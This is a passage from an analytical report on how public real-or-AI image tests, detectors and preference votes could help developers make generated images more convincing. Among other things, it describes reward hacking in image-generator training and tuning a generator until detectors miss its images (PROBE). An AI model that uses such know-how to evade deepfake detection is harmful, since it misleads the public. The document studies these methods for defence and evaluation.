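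GPT-5 and Effort rate the realism of images quite differently. In GPT-5's comparisons with photographs, Google's Nano Banana won 42.2% of the time, nearly as often as the detector-trained model without the prompt rewriter, but its Effort score was only 11.7. Training on PickScore nearly doubled the base model's win rate but slightly lowered its Effort score. Since the two ratings can differ this much, either one could also differ from people's judgments.

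*RealGen* mentions human evaluations in its supplement, but neither the paper's results nor its project page gives figures from them. Such an evaluation is not hard to run, and *Z-Reward* (2026) reports one. It trained a generator on a score that covered realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and match with the prompt. In a blind comparison, professional annotators showed a net preference of 41.3% for the tuned model's images over the original model's. This comparison did not measure the fooling rate, because the annotators did not judge whether any image was a photograph.

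### When the score rises and the images don't improve

Ban and colleagues had a problem with preference scores that researchers call reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found biases in widely used reward models for aesthetics, human preference and how well an image matches its prompt. These biases can pull in opposite directions. In *RealGen*'s experiments, preference rewards pushed the generator towards cartoonish or artistic pictures. Ban and colleagues saw their generator drift towards photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. They treated this as a fault and penalised it with a program that compared each new image with one from an unchanged copy of the generator.

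Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, tried to stop reward hacking by updating the reward model during training. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3 on a fixed copy of PickScore, its average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but human evaluators thought its image quality had fallen. In a second version, whenever the generator's images began to outscore a set of good reference images, they retrained PickScore to tell the two apart. The final score was almost as high, at 22.78, and evaluators preferred the quality of these images in 70% of comparisons with those from the fixed version.

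Updating the judge makes it work like the discriminator of a GAN, which also changes during training. A developer would have to retrain a published detector to use it this way, and a developer able to do that could probably train one from scratch. The approach doesn't need photographs. Mao and colleagues took their reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image, so their judge learned to distinguish one generator's images from another's. Their 12 evaluators rated aesthetics, quality and match with the prompt, but were not asked whether the images looked real.

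### Training both sides together

In *UniGenDet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a detector as parts of a single model. They started from BAGEL, which can make images and answer questions about them, and trained both abilities at once. During this stage, the detector had access to the generator's encoding of an image. They then froze the detector and trained the generator again, moving its internal representation of an image closer to the detector's representation of the real one.

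The generator learned from the detector's internal calculations, which contain much more information than a score. The method therefore needs access to the detector itself, and a public service that returned only verdicts would not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower figure means the two collections are more alike. The distance was 22.9 for the original BAGEL, 19.4 after the joint training and 17.5 after the second stage. The images remained as varied as before, and the score on a test of how well they followed prompts hardly changed, at 0.86 against 0.87.

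Nearly two thirds of that improvement came before the frozen detector began guiding the generator. The joint training also included 80,000 attractive pictures from LAION, a large public collection that also supplied the prompts for the realism test. Some of the gain may come from training on similar pictures. A copy of BAGEL trained on those pictures alone would have shown how much, but the study doesn't include one.

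The detector benefited as well. It was 98.0% accurate on the FakeClue test set, compared with 95.0% without access to the generator's encoding. FakeVLM, a specialised detector, scored slightly higher on FakeClue (98.6%) but lower on two other sets (94.0% against 98.6%, and 97.1% against 98.1%). Zhang and colleagues partly credit the second stage for their detector's accuracy, which seems inconsistent with their design, because the detector is frozen during that stage and can't improve.

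The study used no human judges and doesn't report how often its detector, or any other, catches images from the finished generator. It shows that the generator's images became statistically closer to real ones, but not that they became harder to detect.

### Whether machines and people find the same images hard

A developer could replace human viewers with a program that made the same mistakes. The best comparison so far is Kim and colleagues' test of 19 vision-language models, which copied the design of Kim and Kim's study of people. Each model saw the same four labelled practice portraits as the people had, then judged 198 others one at a time, giving an answer, a confidence rating and a one-sentence reason.

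People had seen ten photographs and ten AI portraits per session, half of the latter from each generator. To match this, the researchers calculated

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=0.5\,a_{\text{real}}+0.25\,a_{\text{ChatGPT-4o}}+0.25\,a_{\text{Imagen 3}}$$

where each $a$ is the share of that kind of image that the model got right. A model that always answered "AI" would score 50%, although two thirds of the 198 portraits were AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol beat adults in their twenties, by 92.8% to 88.5%, by recognising 98.5% of the photographs, 80.3% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 93.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits. Four weeks earlier, none of the 14 models available had scored above 87.1%, so a comparison between machines and people can go out of date within a month.

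Fifteen of the 19 models missed ChatGPT-4o's portraits more often than Imagen 3's, as people did. Claude Fable 5 missed none from either generator, and the other three models missed Imagen 3's slightly more often. Kim and colleagues infer that difficulty depends mostly on the images, and that images that are hard for people to detect are also hard for machines.

Most of the models would have ranked these two generators the same way people did. To train a generator, however, a judge has to pick out the more convincing images from that one generator. Suppose two generators make ten portraits each, and people accept four from the first as real and two from the second. A model might also accept four and two, and so agree with people about which generator is better, but the six portraits it accepted could all be ones that people recognized as generated. Training on its verdicts would then reinforce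 images that don't convince people.

The study doesn't report how well models and people agreed image by image. Outsiders can't easily work this out, because the researchers withheld the list that matches the models' answers to the image files. The portraits also cover only one subject, and people found them much easier than Pavão's pictures, so agreement could differ on a harder test.

Image-by-image agreement matters because it limits how much of a machine's approval carries over to people. Let $m$ be the machine's score for an image and $h$ the score people would give it, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If the two are related in a straight line with correlation $\rho$, then

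$$E[h\mid m]=\rho\,m$$

If a detector's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings, an image that scores two standard deviations above average on the detector will, on average, be rated only one standard deviation above average by people. This applies to picking the best of a generator's existing images. Training the generator on the detector's scores will usually do worse, because of reward hacking and because the correlation may not hold for the new images the generator produces.

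### Response bias

A judge's accuracy depends on how well it can tell two kinds of image apart and on which answer it leans towards when unsure. The leaning is called response bias. Let $H$ be the share of AI images that a judge calls AI, and $F$ the share of real photographs that it wrongly calls AI. Kim and colleagues separate ability from bias with two standard formulas:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

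Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the judge separates real and AI-generated images better. A $c$ of 0 means no leaning, a negative $c$ means a leaning towards "AI", and a positive $c$ means a leaning towards "real".

Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but raised many false alarms, giving it a $d'$ of 3.41 and a $c$ of −0.97. These values include a small correction because $z$ is infinite at 100%. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, about the same as for people in their twenties. With the same $d'$ and no leaning toward either answer, it would have scored about 96%. People's average $c$ was close to 0 in every age group, while the models' values ranged from −1.10 to +1.45.

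A machine with this kind of bias can't reliably measure a fooling rate. The table shows what several judges would have reported about the same portraits, calculated from their accuracies.

| Judge | Fooling rate, ChatGPT-4o | Fooling rate, Imagen 3 | Photographs called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all ages | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 5% | 68% |
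| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 73% | 2% |

ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder to detect for both Llama 4 Maverick and people, but they fooled Llama 4 Maverick more than four times as often. GPT-5.6 Sol's fooling rate was almost identical to people's for ChatGPT-4o, but not for Imagen 3, and it rarely made the same mistakes as people about photographs.

A bias towards answering "real" might also explain why, in *RealGen*, GPT-5 gave the detector-trained images an average of 92.8 out of 100 when it rated them individually, but still picked the photograph in 56.6% of the pairs. The win rate is more trustworthy than the average score because the bias applies to both images in a pair and so mostly cancels out. Kim and colleagues did not test GPT-5, however.

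A judge's constant bias toward one answer does less harm in group-relative training than in measurement, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the bias if the judge gives graded scores. If the judge gives only verdicts, the bias can lead it to give every image in a group the same verdict, which leaves no training signal. Claude Fable 5 called every AI portrait in the test AI-generated, so its verdicts alone would have given a generator no signal. Llama 4 Maverick would have accepted all four portraits in about two thirds of random groups from ChatGPT-4o, and those groups would have given no signal either.

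The models' answers were also unstable. Across six runs, most of them with different practice portraits, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the images. Some of these changes were random, since two of the four models retested with identical instructions still changed roughly one answer in ten.

The reasons models gave would be a poor list of faults for a developer to fix. About half of them mentioned skin or surfaces that looked too smooth. Models that gave this reason were right 24 percentage points more often than usual when the portrait was AI-generated, but 78 points less often when it was a real photograph. The remark mostly showed which answer the model had chosen, whether or not the picture had the fault.

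Adults in their sixties did much worse than those in their twenties, so a model standing in for people would also need to reflect differences between age groups. Kim and colleagues asked four models to answer as a typical participant of each age. The instruction barely changed the scores, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better when answering as someone in their sixties (90.0%) than as someone in their twenties (87.5%). A developer who wanted to know whether an image would fool older viewers would still have to ask older people.

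## What public tests add to developers' own data

A developer knows which images its own model made, so it can combine them with photographs to produce as many labelled examples as it wants without using a public test's answer key. People's judgments about whether images are real or AI-generated are harder to replace, because someone has to look at the images.

### Pairs that need no answer key

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), three of whom work for Tencent, built the training data for *PortraitGen* this way. They wanted more realistic portraits from FLUX.1-dev, the generator that *RealGen* also started from. They started with about 10,000 photographs and had three generators each create a matching image from every photograph's caption, which gave them 30,000 pairs. Microsoft's quiz, Detect Fakes and the two smaller tests described at the start contain just under 2,000 images in total, about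 a twentieth as many images as *PortraitGen* used.

The team then trained a vision-language model to identify which image in a pair looked more AI-generated and which had oilier skin. On 1,000 test pairs, it picked the generated image about 96% of the time. Before this training, the model scored about 51%, and a model from the same family almost thirty times its size scored 54%.

These labels are crude because they always mark the generated image as the more artificial and oilier of the two, even if its skin looks natural and it would fool nearly everyone. Li and colleagues saw this problem and didn't train the model to explain its choices, because it would have had to invent defects in good images. The 96% result therefore shows that the model can recognise images from three generators, but not that it detects what people notice. Crowd answers from a quiz could help with that.

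The team collected its own human judgments by paying professional annotators to rate portraits from 0 to 2 on content, clarity, lighting and colour, and composition. Annotators had to explain every zero, and a visible AI artifact meant a zero for content. The team used more than 90,000 of these annotated samples to train a second reward model, about thirty times the number of annotated images in X-AIGD.

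### A photograph in every group

Li and colleagues used the same group-relative training as *RealGen*, but one of the 12 images in each group was a real photograph. The generator hadn't made the photograph, so there was no record of the steps that led to it. The team reconstructed them by running the generator backwards, from the photograph to noise, and then forwards again. The artifact judge compared every image in the group with every other, and each image's score was the share of comparisons it won:

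$$R_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[\,i\text{ looks less artificial than }j\,]$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose a group has three generated images and one photograph, and the photograph wins all its comparisons. If the judge ranks the others consistently, the four scores are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Leaving the second reward model aside, the photograph's advantage is 1.34 and those of the generated images are 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training reinforces the photograph's steps most strongly, so the generator learns from a picture better than any it produced itself.

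Training raised FLUX.1-dev's average content score from 0.63 to 0.97. The score fell to 0.51 with the two reward models and no photographs, and to 0.61 with photographs and more conventional rewards, so neither the reward models nor the photographs were enough alone. But Qwen-Image, which had none of this training, also scored 0.97. The content score also came from the second reward model, which the generator was trained to score well on, so it isn't a held-out measure. On PickScore, which wasn't used in training, the score rose only slightly, from 22.66 to 22.77.

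The human evidence is limited to five undergraduates, who compared 100 pairs of portraits. Each pair had one portrait from PortraitGen and one from either the original generator or a version tuned by another method. The students favoured PortraitGen on realism, aesthetics and match with the prompt. Li and colleagues didn't need a public quiz to build a training signal, but the students never compared PortraitGen's portraits with photographs, so it is unknown how many more people those portraits would fool.

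### The price of asking people

A developer can measure fooling rates itself by paying people to judge images. At the average pace in Pavão's quiz, matching the half a million judgments from the main phase of Detect Fakes would take about 1,100 hours of viewing time, or roughly $16,000 at $15 an hour. Recruiting people, paying a survey platform and discarding careless answers would add to the cost. A large company could afford even several times $16,000, and the data would cover its current model rather than one from early 2024.

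It may not need new answers at all. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, a project led by Tencent's Hunyuan team, turned a public preference model towards realism by changing the words they gave it. Preference models such as HPS v2.1 score an image together with its prompt. The team scored each image twice, once with added words for the look they wanted, such as "realistic", and once with words for the look they didn't want. They trained on the difference:

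$$r(x)=f(x)\cdot(C_1-C_2)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's numerical description of the image, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are its descriptions of the two texts. Subtracting cancels much of the preference model's bias that doesn't depend on the text, such as HPS v2's tendency to score reddish images higher.

Ten trained annotators, supervised by three experts, rated images from 500 prompts. The share with "excellent" realism rose from 8.2% for the original FLUX.1-dev to 38.9% after training, which took ten minutes on 32 processors and used no new human labels. The annotators were looking for artifacts, not guessing which pictures were photographs, and many of the prompts asked for paintings or animation. Still, training on material that was already public and unrelated to real-or-AI tests greatly improved human ratings of realism.

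### Votes on which picture is better

Developers openly train on the public's answers when those answers are preferences between images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) launched a website where people could generate images for free. A visitor typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor chose again. Visitors agreed to have their prompts and choices published. The site soon collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 people.

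Kirstain and colleagues built the site because such data was usually available only to companies. They used part of the site's data to train PickScore, which took less than an hour on eight processors. Others still use the data. *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs in the second version, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trained generators on the first. Companies with popular products can collect choices as people use them. *HPSv3* (2025), for instance, took labels from choices Midjourney's users made on the chat platform Discord.

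Ban and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that runs Arena, measured how much additional votes help when tuning an image generator. They trained reward models on different numbers of Arena votes, used each to tune FLUX.2-dev, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the tuned generators' images with the original's. They repeated the tuning and comparison with PickScore, a free reward model.

| Preference model | Votes or examples it trained on | Tuned generator preferred |
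|---|---|---|
| Arena's | About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| Arena's | About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| Arena's | About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| Arena's | About 5.6 million | 64.2% |
| PickScore | About 584,000 | 58.1% |

Going from 10,000 votes to 100,000 helped more than adding the next five million. When GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons, the PickScore version won 61.1% of its comparisons and the version using all of Arena's votes won 56.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Still, a developer with only the free model was not far behind the company with the largest collection.

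All these versions also used checklists written by a language model to test whether an image contained what the prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, nothing unwanted. With Arena's votes alone, the tuned generator won 50.7% of comparisons, no better than the original. With the checklists and some further refinements, human voters on the live leaderboard rated the tuned FLUX.2-dev 69 points above the original, which means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons.

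However, preference votes are a poor substitute for realism votes. In *RealGen*'s comparison, preference rewards improved realism much less than detector rewards did. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) show one reason in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were photographs. People tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, even when comparing two photographs or when the instructions asked about image quality.

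The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from these rankings. Attractive AI faces beat less attractive photographs by about 124 points. More attractive photographs beat less attractive AI faces by only about 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. A generator could climb such a leaderboard by making more attractive people. For faces, that might also make its images slightly more convincing. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw only real faces, but believed that some were fake, more often judged the attractive ones to be real.

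### Chatbots and arena data

The best evidence of what developers gain from access to a public test comes from chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a text leaderboard run by the same organisation as the image leaderboard, visitors type a question and vote on two anonymous answers. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every question the site sends to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined.

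To find out whether the data helped, they trained three copies of a small language model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the arena's users, and GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
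| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the models had adapted to the kinds of questions asked in the arena without becoming better overall. They also found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

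Arena replied that the 112% is not a reliable guide to scores on the arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, not by human voters. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the number and attributed it to ArenaHard. Arena is right that nobody measured the effect on human voters, but the experiment does show that training on a test's questions can greatly improve performance on similar ones. Both sides have a stake in the argument, because several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models in the arena, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

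The result only partly applies to images. Chatbot developers gained from seeing what people ask, but a visitor to a real-or-AI quiz doesn't ask for anything. The closest equivalent would be a quiz that ranked generators on a fixed list of prompts. A developer could tune its generator to those prompts and raise its fooling rate in the quiz without raising it elsewhere, much as the language models improved on ArenaHard but not on MMLU.

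Arenas also let developers test models before release, which a finished quiz cannot do. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may test several unreleased models under code names. They get the results privately after at least 1,000 votes, along with conversation data "to help them improve their models". Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. A company can benefit without training on the votes by releasing the version people liked best. Arena ranks image generators too. A real-or-AI test that accepted unreleased generators on similar terms would be far more useful to developers than a downloadable file of old answers.

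### Whether anyone has trained on a quiz

Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that it shares conversations, with identifying details removed, in public datasets and with companies working to improve their models. Quizzes tend to be vaguer about how answers will be used. Roca and colleagues write that Microsoft's quiz collected no personally identifying information and aimed to raise awareness, but they don't say whether the company may train models on the answers. Anonymity wouldn't prevent that, because a reward model can be trained on the images and answers without viewers' names.

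Microsoft offers image generation in its own products, so it is the sort of company that evaluators worry about, and it has access to its own quiz whether or not anyone publishes it. By the time of the paper, the quiz had logged more than 82,500 sessions, far more than the week of play that Roca and colleagues analysed. The same team was building a detector that it says is more than 95% accurate on both photographs and AI images. Nothing in their paper suggests that Microsoft has used the quiz or the detector to tune a generator.

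One quiz, the University of Ljubljana's *Deepfake Challenge*, does announce that it will use visitors' answers in training, but for a detector of fake faces rather than an image generator. The detector is part of a master's thesis and is meant to draw on human perception.

No company is known to have trained a released generator on answers from a public real-or-AI quiz. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies rarely list everything they train on, and a few thousand quiz answers would leave no recognisable trace in a finished model. A developer who read the comments on Detect Fakes and then told annotators to watch for pasted-on backgrounds would have no reason to mention it. Published methods are more informative. Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both describe in detail how they made images more realistic, and neither method uses a quiz.

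### Companies and hobbyists

Without public tests and the datasets and detectors that researchers publish with them, a hobbyist would have fewer options than Tencent. The table compares their options.

| Material | Large developer | Hobbyist or small research group |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled real or AI | Makes its own | Makes its own with a free generator |
| Verdicts on whether images look real | Pays viewers | Asks a few friends, or uses a machine judge |
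| Marked faults | Hires annotators | Labels a few hundred images by hand |
| Preference votes | Collects them from its users | Has almost none |
| A trained detector | Trains its own | Trains a weaker one, or pays to query a general model |

The first row is the same for hobbyists and companies, so withholding an answer key does little to stop even a hobbyist from tuning a generator. The two differ most on work that needs many people. Machine judges have narrowed that gap, since the best now beat adults in their twenties at spotting AI portraits, but they make different mistakes than people do. A hobbyist who wants to know which fakes convince the public would therefore gain more from a free file of half a million human verdicts than would a company that could buy its own.

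Ban and colleagues' public release shows that a small amount of free material can improve an image generator. They set aside 1,000 of their 10,000 training prompts for publication and repeated the training using only those and PickScore. The tuned generator beat the original in 61.5% of comparisons, against 62.6% with all 10,000 prompts. FLUX.2-dev has 32 billion parameters, so most home computers can't handle the training, but a university group could rent the computing power. If one group posts its tuned generator online, people who couldn't train one themselves can download it.

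## What openness gives to detectors and to the public

Tuning a generator against a detector produces images that the detector misses, and defenders can use those images to train a better one. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Detectors Fail*, with a method they call PROBE. They were trying to make detectors work across generators, since a detector trained on one generator's images often fails on another's.

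PROBE first trains the generator so that the detector more often classifies its images as real. A penalty keeps each image close to what the original generator would have made, because otherwise the generator could fool the detector with broken pictures. PROBE then trains the detector on 20,000 of the adjusted generator's images, labelled as fake, along with photographs and ordinary generated images.

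Cao and colleagues tried this with two detectors and tested them on seven public benchmarks, which include many generators not used in training. Accuracy in the table is the average of a detector's accuracy on real and on generated images.

| Detector | Generator used in training | Before PROBE | After PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 63.5% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.4% | 93.9% |

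The DINOv2 detector also improved from 83.7% to 93.8% on images from six GANs and one autoregressive model, even though PROBE had steered only a diffusion model. More training data explains only part of the improvement. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images raised the ResNet-50 detector's accuracy by 4.6 points, while adding the same number of PROBE's images raised it by 13.1 points.

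The gains were uneven. The ResNet-50 detector still did no better than guessing on images from BigGAN, Adobe Firefly and DALL-E 2, and the DINOv2 detector reached only 66.8% on FLUX.

### Who retrains last

PROBE's first stage tunes a generator until the current detector often misses its images, which is also what a forger would do. The second stage produces a better detector, but a forger can then tune the generator against that one too, so the advantage tends to lie with whoever retrained last. If a detector's owner publishes it and never updates it, that will always be the forger. An owner who keeps retraining in private has a better chance of staying ahead.

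Cao and colleagues found that a second and third round of PROBE added only 1.3 and 0.7 points to the ResNet-50 detector's average. The averages come from benchmarks whose generators nobody had tuned against the improved detector. They don't measure how often it would catch a generator tuned that way, so the small later gains don't mean that the defender wins after one round.

Retraining takes little enough computation that the defender can repeat it. For the smaller detector, both stages took about 31 hours on a single processor. But the defender needs a generator it can modify, which rules out commercial ones such as Midjourney unless their owners cooperate.

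A forger who can't reach a private detector may still fool it by practising on another. When Cao and colleagues steered the generator with three different detectors, the resulting images largely overlapped, which suggests that the detectors had similar weaknesses. But all three were trained on the same Stable Diffusion images, so detectors with different training might share fewer weaknesses.

### What a harder test reveals

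*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.43 million images, covering 42 generators, including recent commercial ones, built to find out where detectors fail. A detector can do well on an easier test just by noticing that the photographs and the generated images show different subjects. To prevent this, the team based its prompts on real photographs and applied the same filters to both kinds of image.

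For the hardest part, REALIS-Expert, they kept only images of a type that was about equally common among photographs and generated images. If $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ describe how common images like $x$ are in each group, judged by content, composition and quality, the rule is

$$\left|\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\right|\le 0.5$$

Since $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65, neither group can be more than 1.65 times as common as the other around any image that passes. About 12% of the images passed.

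Gushchin and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random photograph. Guessing gives 50%. Applying the rule lowered the average AUC of existing detectors only slightly, from 82.6% to 80.9%, but keeping only the hardest generators lowered it to 72.3%. Detection therefore depended much more on the generator than on the image's content.

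Ordinary image processing lowered detectors' scores even more. The team put the images through random combinations of compression, blurring, resizing and other changes, many of which happen when people share pictures online. The published detector RINE had an AUC of 97.3% on GenImage, an older benchmark, but 44.3% on the processed Expert images. The best score for a conventional detector on the processed images was 55.0% without training on REALIS and 75.2% with it. Training on REALIS raised RINE's score on the processed images to 63.4%, but lowered its GenImage score to 88.2%.

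A detector with a high AUC can also have a poorly chosen cut-off. The detector DMID had an AUC of about 92% on images from the version of FLUX that Shen and colleagues had tuned for realism, but at its standard setting it caught only 35% of them. A newsroom could catch more by lowering the cut-off, but would then flag more real photographs.

Gushchin and colleagues have released part of the dataset and promise the rest once their paper is accepted. They are waiting to stay anonymous during peer review, not to keep the images from generator developers. The dataset includes no crowd answers, which would have been more useful to those developers than the images.

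### How long a detector stays useful

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested detectors on images from the social network X. The test set contained 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that users' notes helped identify as AI-generated, and an equal number of real photographs with misleading captions. The detector RINE caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025, and B-Free fell from 70.7% to 41.7%. False alarms stayed about the same, so the drop was not simply due to a general shift towards labelling images as real.

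Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to newer generators. Their sample leaves out fakes that no user flagged, and some of the labels are wrong. Gemma 3, one of the models they tested, had also helped label the images. This may have raised its score, but the score still fell from 82.2% to 62.2%.

A detector can lose accuracy without anyone trying to evade it. Cao and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Realistic Vision, a version tuned on high-quality pictures to make images that look more like photographs. Most detectors did well on the original's images and much worse on those Realistic Vision made with the same prompts and settings.

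A detector trained on images from one current generator can fail on images from another. *SciFigDetect* (2026) trained Effort, the detector that *RealGen* had used as a held-out judge, on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana. Effort was 97.6% accurate on that generator's figures but only 28.4% accurate on those from OpenAI's GPT. When it was trained on both, its average accuracy rose to 95.6%. This shows the value of training on images from many generators, but not how well the detector would do on a new one.

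*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) models the decline as a detector losing a fixed share of its advantage over guessing with each new generation of fakes. If the detector starts with an advantage of $e$ and keeps a share $d$ each time, its AUC after $k$ generations is

$$\text{AUC}_k=\frac{1}{2}+e\,d^{\,k}$$

If the AUC starts at 95% and $d=0.4$, for example, the next three values are 68%, 57% and 53%. In the paper's experiments, performance fell to chance level within three generations even with the best training strategy.

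Other detectors seem to stay accurate for longer. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents FOX, which had an average AUC of 96.1% across 33 generators and 93.4% on the 14 released after December 2024. The researchers took that cutoff from the dataset they used to choose the final version of FOX, not from its training data, which may include newer images. The result is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't reliably show how well FOX would handle future generators.

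The owner of a detector may not notice that it is failing. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) points out that a detector can look reliable on familiar generators while missing many images from a new one. A regular supply of new labelled images would expose the problem. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) recommends training detectors on images from older generators and testing them on images from newer ones, in order of release, and does this with AI-GenBench, a benchmark of 36 generators from 2017 to 2024.

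### What people learn from examples

People can improve after seeing only a few examples. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 192 participants judged a set of images, studied two examples and then took the test again. Their accuracy on AI images rose from 42.1% to 55.9%, and on real images from 77.5% to 81.9%.

Most of the improvement came from degraded copies. Averaged over the study's two groups, accuracy on AI images rose by 19 points for copies shared on social media and by 15 points for copies printed, scanned or photographed from a screen, but by only 7 points for the original files. Participants may have learned more about what sharing does to a picture than about the mistakes generators make. Everyone saw the examples, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from practice.

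*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans and included a comparison group. The best lesson, written tips with example images, improved recognition of AI images by 13 points without making people more suspicious of real ones. The tips without images improved it by 7.5 points. Practice with right-or-wrong feedback, the lesson most like a public quiz, gave no reliable improvement. The effects had disappeared after two weeks.

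### The intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson that used 50 AI images and seven photographs. The analysts judged 40 images each time, all from the Detect Fakes collection. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026). The researchers attribute most of the improvement to better recognition of real photographs.

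The true gain was probably smaller. Some analysts saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, while the others saw them in the opposite order. The paper's regression results imply these averages:

| Order | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 72% | 73% | 1 point |
| B, then A | 68% | 78% | 10 points |

The published gain of nine points is the difference between the two changes, but the effect of the lesson is their average. Let $a$ and $b$ be the accuracy on each set without training, and $t$ the gain from the lesson. One group's accuracy changes by $b+t-a$ and the other's by $a+t-b$, so

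$$\text{average}=t,\qquad \text{difference}=2(a-b)$$

The difference doesn't contain $t$ and only shows that set A was easier. The average is about 5.5 points. The paper's figure for portraits confirms that something is wrong, because adding the reported gain of 39.8 points to the starting accuracy of 69.3% gives 109%.

Averaging the changes for each kind of image gives a gain of about 8 points on AI images and 3 on photographs, the reverse of the published pattern. A separate analysis in the paper, which averages the two orders correctly, still found that the analysts became significantly better at telling the two kinds of image apart. The AI images all came from generators available in 2024, and nobody retested the analysts later.

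### Lessons that fit one generator

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared a general training course with courses about a single generator. The 524 participants judged faces from one of five generators before and after training. The general course had a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five generators. Each single-generator course had a one- to three-minute video and five questions. The table shows accuracy when people saw one image at a time.

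| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% to 67.6% | 58.0% to 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% to 72.0% | 65.1% to 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% to 77.3% | 70.0% to 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

The advantage of specific training was clearest for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. For the three GANs at the top of the table, the difference in gains could be due to chance. General training made people worse on the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test because they more often mistook real photographs for fakes.

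The generators' flaws differ enough to explain why specific lessons worked better. In Guo and colleagues' sample, more than half of the GAN faces with glasses had mismatched frames or lenses, but none of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5 faces did, so learning to check the glasses would help little with GPT-5. More than half of the faces from those two generators looked too perfect, while none of the GAN faces did.

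People who took a specific course were tested on the generator they had just studied. Someone who sees an unfamiliar picture online usually doesn't know which generator made it, if any, so the advantage would probably be smaller in everyday life. The study suggests that a lesson loses value when the generator changes, but it doesn't measure how much, because it didn't test people on a generator other than the one they had studied.

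Five months later, 342 participants returned, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. They also did about as well on new images, but those images came from the same five generators and had the same kinds of flaws. A company might have released a better model in those five months. A lesson helps only as long as people remember it and the generator still makes the mistake. Guo and colleagues warn that any fixed list of flaws will soon be out of date.

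As with blinking, developers have ordinary reasons to fix mismatched glasses or waxy skin. So if viewers become worse at spotting a company's images a year after a test comes out, that alone doesn't show the company used the test.

### Which benefits need full release

Most of these benefits don't require testers to publish everything. The table gives the least exposure that would probably be enough for each.

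| Benefit | What it requires | Least exposure needed |
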